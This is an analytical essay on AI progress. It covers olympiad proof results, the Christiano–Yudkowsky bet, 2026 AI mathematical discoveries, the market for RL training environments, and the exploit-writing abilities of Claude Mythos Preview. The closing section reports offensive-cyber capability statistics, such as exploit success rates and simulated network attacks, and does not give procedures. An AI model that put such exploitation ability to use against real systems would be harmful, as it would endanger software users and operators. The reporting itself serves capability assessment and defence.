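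The higher score also does not prove that the general models had overtaken AlphaProof. Epoch AI compared the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved in 2025 were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and the 2025 contest had no problem of similar difficulty. Epoch AI considers reliability the real achievement, because each model submitted one solution per problem and left no logical gap in any of the five, without a proof checker.

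By 2026 a general assistant could earn a perfect score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model wrote four solutions to each of that year's olympiad problems without tools. A panel of three models judged all 24 correct, and human experts gave full marks to the one solution per problem that they graded. Anthropic describes the training only in general terms.

| System | Year | Score | Gold cutoff | Form of proof | Limit |
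|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | 28 | 29 | formal | none; up to three days |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | 35 | 35 | prose | 4.5 hours per session |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | 35 | 35 | prose | 4.5 hours per session |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 42 | 29 | prose | 256,000 tokens per solution |

### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree about whether AI progress will be smooth, had both estimated the probability that an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave less than 8% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano's first estimate was below 4%, but he raised it after looking at problems and medal cutoffs, as he explained on the page of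 a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky won because he had given it the higher probability, 16% to Christiano's 8%. Under a scoring rule Christiano had proposed in advance, based on the ratio of their probabilities, Yudkowsky earns log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about 0.13 bits. A reader who had trusted the two equally and considered the bet a fair test of their views would now favour Yudkowsky two to one. Christiano thought a smaller shift was reasonable, because neither of them had considered the question carefully.

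Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and none did. In 2025 no model solved the sixth problem. In 2024 AlphaProof solved the problem that the fewest students solved, but it wasn't the hardest under the rule Christiano had set. His rule counted the sixth problem as the hardest, unless the sixth was algebra and the third was combinatorics, in which case it counted the third. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof didn't solve the third.

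Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI progress more than the slow improvement from scaling models up. It might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt rise in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. A gold medal won without solving the hardest problems would move him in the same direction, but less.

He also saw limits to the bet. Theorem proving had no trend to extrapolate, and it had attracted so little investment that a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in fields where many people compete. It also had little economic value. After the 2025 results, the startup Mechanize made a similar point, estimating that automating mathematics would be worth less than 1% as much as automating software engineering. Yudkowsky stressed in the comments that they had settled on this bet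 only after he had named several events that he considered likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends.

These reservations were written three years before the result, so they deserve more weight than excuses made afterwards, and they fit what happened. Well-funded teams moved into a neglected field, and progress was then fast, much as Christiano's account of human evolution would predict. But his argument is less useful for forecasting, because a company can turn a neglected ability into a heavily targeted one within months by building tasks for it, and outsiders may learn of this only from the result.

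### Other forecasts of the gold medal

Forecasters as a group also predicted an AI gold medal too late, though their error shrank each year, from eighteen years in 2021 to one in 2024. According to figures that Mowshowitz reproduces, the median predicted date was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. The biggest revision came between 2021 and 2022, long before any system was near a medal, so it can't have been a response to olympiad scores.

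By the summer of 2024, it was common to expect AI to win a gold medal within a few years, but few people expected a general model writing prose to do it. Greg Burnham, who was fairly happy with the predictions he had published beforehand, wrote that he had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon. Brown said the result had surprised many researchers at OpenAI. Wei recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and thinking that everyone else was too optimistic.

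Wei also noted that AI had mastered four tests in order of how long the best humans need per problem, which is about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, one minute for MATH, ten for AIME and 100 for the IMO. Each step is a tenfold increase, which makes the progress look smooth. But Wei chose the tests with hindsight, and the sequence gives no estimate of how long AI should take to get from one test to the next.

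The companies were trying to get better at proofs, so nobody there was surprised by the direction of the improvement. But they couldn't foresee when somebody would find a way to reward a proof written in prose. Extrapolating a training curve, as Khatri and colleagues did, would not have helped, because such a curve applies only to a given training method.

### Discoveries in 2026

In July 2025 it was an open question whether olympiad skill would lead to research. Sheryl Hsu, of OpenAI's team, wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if models were deriving new theorems by the next year. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard disagreed that being able to solve IMO problems would make machines useful in research. He had arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal but could not have helped any of the research mathematicians there. Daniel Litt, another mathematician, compared the hour and a half that contestants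 have for each problem with the months or years that research takes.

Hsu's guess came true within ten months. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a finer grid that does slightly better and conjectured that no arrangement could beat it by much. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor, n^0.014, is only about 1.3 for a hundred million points, but it grows without limit, and Erdős's conjecture ruled out any extra factor that grows as a fixed power of n.

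Erdős's grid can be understood through numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. OpenAI's model replaced them with more complicated number systems with more symmetries, which produce more unit distances. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for a question about points in a plane.

The second result came in July. A polynomial map turns each point (x, y, z) into another by formulas made of sums and products. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches volume near a point, and wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map can be reversed nearby. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to 1939, held that a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be reversed as a whole, by another polynomial map. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old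 Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post in which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found by the model Claude Fable. The three coordinates of the new point are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), which can be checked by hand, so no inverse exists. Buzzard told Fortune that somebody had checked the result in Lean before he woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it independently in Isabelle, another proof checker (2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*).

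A third result came from an Anthropic employee, not a mathematician, who asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Under the hypothesis, all the zeros that matter for prime numbers lie on one line. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) calls the finding an "unintended byproduct".

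### Was research ability a target?

OpenAI said that its proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or directed at this problem. The model could still have had a great deal of mathematical training. Brown had said that the data collected before the 2025 olympiad would go into later models. OpenAI tested the new model on a collection of Erdős problems to find out whether such models could contribute to research, but it did not say whether it had also built training tasks for research. Anthropic explained how its staff had prompted Claude in the zeta work, but not what tasks it had trained Claude on.

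Without those details, the best evidence is the kind of discoveries made. The unit distance proof applies known tools in an unexpected place, and Claude's result on the zeros combines two existing lines of work. Both required long arguments in which every step had to hold, and training on proofs rewards the same thing. I would guess that the ability came mostly from practice on problems that could be graded, along with far more time to think. An unsolved problem is similar to a training task once a checker exists. Lean can check a proof of an open conjecture as easily as one from a textbook, and AlphaProof already trained on statements that weren't labelled true or false.

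Easy checking also makes rare successes useful. Claude tried 650 ideas on the Riemann hypothesis, and none worked. In a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself. Two developed the key ideas, and 13 checked the arguments.

The solution to a conjecture can seem sudden even if the chance of solving it has been rising for months. After verifying the unit distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models succeeded on the problem with different amounts of computing power. If it had tracked such success rates on many open problems across successive models, it might have foreseen the result. OpenAI called the progress "not unexpected", but did not point to an earlier forecast with a date. Hsu's remark is the closest to such a forecast, but she did not name a problem or give a probability.

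Tests can also miss an ability because of how people ask for it. Claude doubted at first that it could make progress on the zeros, and the employee's later messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks these messages helped, and used similar encouragement in the prompt that led to the Jacobian counterexample. A developer who had asked only once and accepted Claude's initial doubt would have underestimated the model.

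Choosing good questions may be harder to train. Buzzard said in July 2026 that machines were "abysmal" at it and produced questions that were either boring or obviously true or false. Nobody has a grader for an interesting question, so one would expect targeted training to leave a gap here. But Claude changed its question while working on the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, took the result as further evidence that AI can do research and not only solve the problems people give it.

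## Environments for office and software work: the market and the published results

Lean can check a proof of any mathematical statement, but no program can check office work in general. To train a model to file expense reports, somebody has to copy the expense software, write the requests and build a grader for each one. AI developers buy many such tasks from outside companies. Barber and Denain describe in detail what developers order and how much they pay, based on interviews from around January 2026.

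### Sellers and prices

Some sellers are startups that build only environments. Others are older data companies, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to supply mainly human-labelled examples and can staff a large project quickly. AI developers also build environments themselves, which avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities confidential. Barber and Denain think it likely that developers' partnerships with software makers, such as Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, often involve work on environments or tasks.

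The first orders were for mathematics and code. By the time of the interviews, one interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said they were easy to create but didn't transfer as well to other abilities. Demand for code remained strong, and the tasks were becoming more like a programmer's real job, with an issue tracker and an editor as well as a failing test. Much of the growth was in enterprise workflows, such as updating customer records, making a pivot table or turning a brief into slides. One founder expected these to "explode" in 2026, because AI developers look for work that is valuable and quantifiable.

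| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | about $2,400 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

The estimate for computing power comes from Mechanize, which itself builds environments. If the estimate is right, training on a task usually costs more than buying it, so a cheap task with a faulty grader can waste far more money than it saves.

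In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, and training on all of them would take another $1.2 billion of computing power. The money would buy fewer tasks if it also had to cover the software they run in, since a $300,000 copy of Slack that supports 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. If $2,000 is the non-exclusive price, $1 billion would buy only 100,000 to 125,000 exclusive tasks. Even so, $1 billion is small compared with OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing power for research and development, which Barber and Denain put at around $19 billion.

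The premium for exclusive rights is about what a seller could earn by selling the same task to four or five developers. When developers buy the cheaper, non-exclusive rights, their competitors may train models on the same tasks, so several companies' models could improve at the same kind of work at about the same time.

### The market in late 2026

Mercor's revenue gives some idea of how much developers now spend. It was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), which summarises a report by The Information. Those companies paid Mercor roughly $560 million in six months, but that includes other work, such as experts grading models' answers. In July Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a startup that builds simulated workplaces. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation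 of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with US data companies. This figure also covers more than environments. In China, a record of a user's actions in an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). A complete record of someone doing an office task can cost about 10,000 yuan ($1,500).

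Prices are high partly because the work needs experts. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys to help train models (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). The startup Plato pays professionals in fields such as accounting, customer support and healthcare administration to rebuild their own jobs as simulations, and another supplier, micro1, plans to spend $1 billion on company data for similar simulations (Stanciuc, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn*, 2026).

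Suppliers also have to keep making tasks harder as models learn to solve them. Halluminate, a nine-person company, sells environments for financial work, and its customers include four of the top five closed-model developers in the US. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that its environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Added complexity can come from longer tasks, harder reasoning or more files.

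Anyone who could see a developer's orders would have a good idea of where its next model was likely to improve. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, after Meta invested in the data supplier Scale AI, other developers cut back their business with Scale so that Meta wouldn't see which data they wanted most.

The orders would still not show how much a model will improve, since even the buyers need to run tests to learn whether a purchase worked. 硅星人 reports that Chinese developers have started to calculate the return on the data they buy, partly by comparing training with and without it, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data proved disorganised.

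### DeepSeek-V3.2: from synthetic tasks to unfamiliar tools

DeepSeek published one such test in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model trained with RL on about 85,000 agent tasks, as well as reasoning problems and general requests.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | real search tools |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | real code repositories |
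| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | real programming notebooks |
| General agent tasks | 4,417 | 1,827 synthetic environments |

For the general tasks, DeepSeek had an AI agent build the environments. The agent starts with a category, such as planning a trip, then collects data from the internet and stores it in a database. Next it writes the tools, which are small functions that look things up, such as all the hotels in a city. It then writes a simple task, a program that solves the task using only those tools, and a grader that checks the solution. If the grader rejects the solution, the agent corrects the solution or the grader until the solution passes. The agent then makes the task harder in stages, adding tools when the existing ones are not enough.

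One of the resulting tasks asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurants that day must cost no more than 350 yuan in total and have ratings of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The conditions are looser for cheaper hotels. A model has to search through many combinations to find a valid plan, which the grader can check with a few comparisons.

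DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, so even this automated process was limited by what the model could already do. The tasks were still difficult. On a sample of 50, the earlier model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solved 12% with one attempt at each, and GPT-5 solved 62%. OpenAI is very unlikely to have trained GPT-5 on these tasks, since DeepSeek generated them itself, but it may have used similar ones.

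DeepSeek trained a supervised fine-tuned version of V3.2 with RL on the synthetic general tasks alone, to see whether this training carried over to other tools. It switched off extended reasoning to keep that from affecting the result. It then tested the model on three benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company while another model plays the customer. MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark test whether an agent can work with outside services, such as a web browser or the code-hosting site GitHub, through a standard connection called MCP.

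The model improved substantially on all three benchmarks. V3.2-Exp, whose RL for agents had covered only search and code, did no better than the fine-tuned model. DeepSeek says none of the benchmarks' environments or tools appeared in its RL training.

This is evidence that practice with one set of tools can improve performance with another, and that practice in search and code may not be enough. But DeepSeek gives the gains only in a chart, without error margins. V3.2-Exp was also trained separately, so it may have differed from the new model in more than its training tasks. And the new tools were fairly similar to the old ones. Looking up hotels in a database and satisfying a list of conditions is relevant practice for rebooking a flight, even if the model has never seen the airline's system.

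The finished model did well on the same kinds of test. The table gives success rates in percent and adds Tool-Decathlon, another test that requires many tools. Kimi K2 Thinking was a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Test | V3.2 without extended reasoning | V3.2 with extended reasoning | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 77.2 | 80.3 | 74.3 | 80.2 |
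| MCP-Universe | 38.6 | 45.9 | 35.6 | 47.9 |
| MCP-Mark | 26.5 | 38.0 | 20.4 | 50.9 |
| Tool-Decathlon | 25.6 | 35.2 | 17.6 | 29.0 |

Extended reasoning added 11.5 points on MCP-Mark but only 3.1 on τ²-bench. The final scores therefore depend on more than practice with tools, so we can't tell from them how much the 4,417 general tasks contributed.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports that synthetic data is central to RL for agents in several leading open models, but that their developers haven't released it. *Agent World Model* (2026) offers a public alternative, a program that generated 1,000 environments covering subjects such as shopping, travel and finance. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate the tools themselves, generated 6,800 environments, and trained Qwen3 models on recorded solutions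 to the tasks. The models improved on several tool-use benchmarks, including some with real online services. This supports DeepSeek's result, although these models learned by imitation.

### From reported failures to new tasks

DeepSeek now also uses synthetic environments to fix particular weaknesses. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) explains that employees submit cases in which a model failed. An automated system then builds an environment for more RL by recreating the tools, user requests and conditions that led to the failure. Several agents attempt each new task, and another checks their attempts for factual errors, mismatches between the instructions and the grading, and ways to cheat.

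If an employee notices that the model fails to update a spreadsheet after a customer changes an order, DeepSeek can generate tasks that train that specific skill. This gives the company a fairly direct way to steer its models, but only for failures that someone has noticed and reported. Those are likely to come from the kinds of work that DeepSeek's own employees do.

*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a list of occupations, and generates 112,686 office tasks covering 612 occupations. It used the tasks for imitation learning, without RL, so the study shows how far a large collection of environments can improve a model's office work, but not what RL would have added.

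The hard part was making sure each task could be completed. In one example, the model has to choose a supplier of shipping cartons. A reference file contains the demand forecasts and price quotations, and the request gives rules about the timing of costs. The system plans such a task backwards from the recommendation, listing the calculations behind it and then the facts those calculations need, and decides where the model should find each fact. An agent then attempts the task. If it gets stuck because, for example, one supplier's freight charge is missing, the system adds the charge but leaves the comparison of suppliers to the model.

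A stronger "teacher" model then completed the tasks, making about 63 tool calls on average. Zeng and colleagues trained three smaller models to imitate it. One of them rose from 879 to 1565 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that compares models using the Elo ratings used in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, the trained version would beat the original about 98% of the time.

Much of such a gain depends on the teacher. On the same tasks, imitating a stronger teacher instead of a weaker one added 235 points, equivalent to winning about 79% of comparisons. Better planning and repair of the tasks together added 81 points, equivalent to winning about 61%. The larger models benefited more from additional tasks, though the gains diminished as the collection grew.

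At the prices Barber and Denain heard, 112,686 tasks would cost between $23 million and $225 million. Zeng and colleagues had language models write most of the material, so they paid largely for computing power instead of experts' time. If automatically generated tasks are good enough, the cost of teaching a model one skill at a time could fall a lot.

### What spending on environments implies

Patel thinks it is pointless to train models in skills one by one if they will soon learn on the job. Companies know their own models well and still pay for this training, which suggests that they expect the models to keep needing it. If models won't soon learn on the job, Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, human-level AI is not imminent.

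One reply is that teaching a model a skill costs little per user. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 tasks to make a model reliable with spreadsheets, and each task costs $2,000 to buy and $2,400 in computing power. The total is $4.4 million, or 44 cents per user if ten million people use the model. A model that learned on the job might have to learn spreadsheets separately for each user, unless its copies could share what they learned. A developer would therefore have good reason to buy the tasks even if it expected models to learn on the job within a year or two.

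This weakens Patel's argument for common software but not for skills that only one company needs. Few other users would share the cost of training a model to close the books the way one accounting firm does. According to Foody, a growing number of companies want to train open models on their own work, and Mercor now sells them data and evaluations for it. Companies would need this less if models could pick up a firm's procedures in the first few weeks, as new employees do. But Foody is selling the service, and he also gives lower running costs as a reason for companies to train their own models, so the demand isn't clear evidence that models generalise poorly.

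### Environments modelled on benchmarks

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is more worried about which skills developers choose. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, he told Patel that models did very well on difficult tests but that their economic impact lagged far behind. He described a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

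Sutskever thinks the choice of training data may explain part of this gap. Developers pretrain on nearly all the text they can get, so they don't have to decide which skills it should teach. They do have to choose every RL environment, and they want good scores when the model is released, so he suspects that they "take inspiration from the evals", often without meaning to. He also believes that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", so training modelled on tests raises test scores more than it improves other work.

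Sutskever describes two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

Karpathy's 2025 review describes the resulting abilities as jagged. Models improve sharply in areas where a program can check the answer and can remain surprisingly weak elsewhere. Benchmarks also need checkable answers, so developers can easily build training tasks that closely resemble them. A high score may then be weak evidence of how well a model does work that the benchmark only roughly represents.

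Some evidence from the market supports this account. 硅星人 cites reports of Chinese companies buying questions specifically to climb leaderboards. Halluminate is more open about using tests to guide training. It tests models on financial work, looks for where they fail, and builds environments aimed at those failures. Its August 2026 benchmark has 88 tasks based on anonymised private-equity deals, and the best of seven leading models scored 51%. One task involves revising a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings, while the terms of the deal keep changing. Models missed required changes or relied on instructions that had since been replaced.

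Training on such failures could help with real deals, because the benchmark is close to the real work. Modelling environments on a test does more harm when the test is a poor substitute for the job or contains errors. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair. 硅星人 reports that 59.4% of the 138 problems examined had substantial faults. A developer that had built its environments to match those problems would have trained its model partly on the test's mistakes.

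Benchmarks also leave out most jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks for agents with a standard list of 18,797 work tasks and found that they covered 924, or about 5%. The benchmarks covered 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Mercor sells evaluations, so it has an interest in finding gaps, and its map leaves out developers' private tests. Still, if environments follow benchmarks, the map gives a rough forecast of where agents will improve first. *WorkFactory* covers 612 occupations, which shows that a training set need not have the same gaps.

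### Can variety produce general skill?

Mechanize is more optimistic about piecemeal training, and would profit if developers acted on its view. It compares current RL to language models before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, when developers usually fine-tuned a model separately for each task. GPT-3 had trained on so much varied text that it could often handle a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Mechanize expects RL on a large enough variety of environments to have a similar effect. The spending on individual skills that Patel takes as a bad sign would then help produce general ability.

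Patel raised much the same choice with Sutskever, who co-founded the startup Safe Superintelligence. Developers could keep adding environments until they covered every kind of judgement they wanted, or look for a training method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at something else. Sutskever favours new research over simply scaling up the current approach.

DeepSeek's comparison partly supports both Mechanize and Sutskever. The model trained on general tasks improved with tools it had never practised on, as Mechanize would expect. It had trained in about 1,800 environments, which is few compared with the number of programs that office workers use. But training agents on search and code did not help with customer service or outside services, which fits Sutskever's claim that models generalise poorly from narrow practice. It also fits the single-subject experiments, in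 which gains often did not carry over to other domains.

The comparison can't show whether variety itself was responsible, because the general tasks were both more varied than the search and code tasks and more similar to the benchmarks. A developer could separate the two effects by holding the total number of tasks constant, varying the number of environments they come from, and testing the models on work unlike any of them. Mechanize's case would be much stronger if 4,000 tasks from 2,000 environments led to better results than 4,000 from 20, and if the advantage extended to unfamiliar kinds of work. DeepSeek did not vary the number of environments in this way.

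DeepSeek improved the model by changing its weights before testing it, so the result also doesn't show whether models will soon learn on the job. It can still help a developer decide what to buy. More coding tasks may do little for an agent that deals with customers, while a modest number of varied tool-use tasks may help even with software that nobody has copied for training.

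## Claude Mythos Preview: an ability its developer says it did not train

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown security flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploited them. Developers buy environments to train abilities they want, but Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained this one. It considered the ability too dangerous to release widely. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair their software before similar models became common.

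The announcement covered two skills, discovery and exploitation. Discovery means finding a vulnerability, a mistake in software that could let an outsider do something the software is supposed to prevent. Exploitation means writing an exploit, a program or input that uses the mistake, for instance to take control of the machine. Some mistakes are fairly easy to find but very hard to exploit.

### From two working exploits to 181

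Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in another 29.

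In the version of the test described in Anthropic's system card, the model received 50 groups of crashes and made 250 attempts, five starting from each group. If the 181 successes came from those attempts, the success rate was 72%. Anthropic measured 70.8% in a later run of the same test.

Almost all of the successes used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could use four flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The test left out the browser's outer layers of protection, so these exploits would not have been enough to attack an ordinary Firefox user.

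Anthropic also ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash they caused on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control of the program (tier 5).

| Tier | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 150–175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 595 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

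Mythos Preview caused two to four times as many crashes in the two milder tiers as the older models did, depending on whether the older models' counts for those tiers overlap. It reached the top tier on ten programs, all with the latest security fixes, while the older models reached it on none.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers isolated puzzles and a simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute estimates that the network attack, which has 32 steps, would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, so progress looks more gradual when measured by steps than by finished attacks.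 The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes results on two benchmarks that outside researchers developed soon after the announcement. The results on both also show a large difference in exploitation. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of them, and no other model did so with any of them when all the models used the same software set-up. On ExploitGym, which has 898 repaired flaws from a wider range of programs, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times within the two-hour limit, compared with 15 times for Opus 4.6.

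Because a model may have read about known flaws during pretraining, Anthropic also had Mythos Preview search for unknown ones. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The whole search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Carlini and colleagues write that the model found thousands of other serious flaws. Maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws it found by April, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest and outsiders could not check them. Contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports agreed with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

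### Exploitation improved more clearly than discovery

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the jump is much less certain than the Firefox result suggests.

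Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, so Epoch AI had to judge discovery mainly by how many flaws companies reported. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, so companies were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

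The code library curl was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mostly improved on them by judging better which flaws mattered and raising fewer false alarms.

A later version of Anthropic's crash test shows the same difference. Anthropic reports that, on about 830 entry points, Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. Mythos Preview gained complete control of 12 programs, while Opus 4.8 gained complete control of none.

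Epoch AI also points out that testers used two versions of Mythos Preview. An early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. In later UK tests, Mythos Preview completed a network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three, and completed an attack on a simulated industrial system in three of ten, which it had not been able to do before. The early checkpoint could already work as an agent, so its pretraining was probably over. Much of the lead over GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have come from RL or other later training, although comparing the checkpoints doesn't show which training tasks were responsible.

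### What Anthropic expected

Six months before the announcement, Anthropic wrote in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) that AI had reached an inflection point in cybersecurity and that progress "could become quite fast". It did not say when it expected this progress or how large it would be. It also found that a single attempt was a poor measure of a model's ability, since its Sonnet 4.5 model found new flaws in 5% of software projects with one attempt and in more than 33% with 30.

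In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". That was true of Opus 4.6, but an early version of Mythos Preview had been in use inside the company since February 24. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable in general, and Anthropic was worried enough to hold it back from wide internal use for a 24-hour safety review, which it had never done before. The system card does not mention an earlier prediction about exploits.

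Some of the evidence might have supported one. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, but an ability at that level can become reliable quickly.

Another of Anthropic's tests measures how much simulated money a model can steal from smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency. The total doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5. Anthropic expected this growth to level off eventually, but the total doubled every 0.7 months for later models, including Mythos Preview. The test uses just 12 contracts, so one large theft can change the total a lot. Still, Mythos Preview would have surprised somebody following this measure less than somebody counting working Firefox exploits.

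### Explanation one: better programming

According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these capabilities, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements make the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

This is plausible because attacking software requires many of the same skills as repairing it, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out why it fails and using the result of each attempt to decide what to do next. But Opus 4.6 was already a strong programmer, and it almost always failed to write a working Firefox exploit. That counts against the argument, made by some outside commentators, that the jump needs no special explanation because a very good programming agent will almost automatically be a good attacker, especially since so much software is badly defended.

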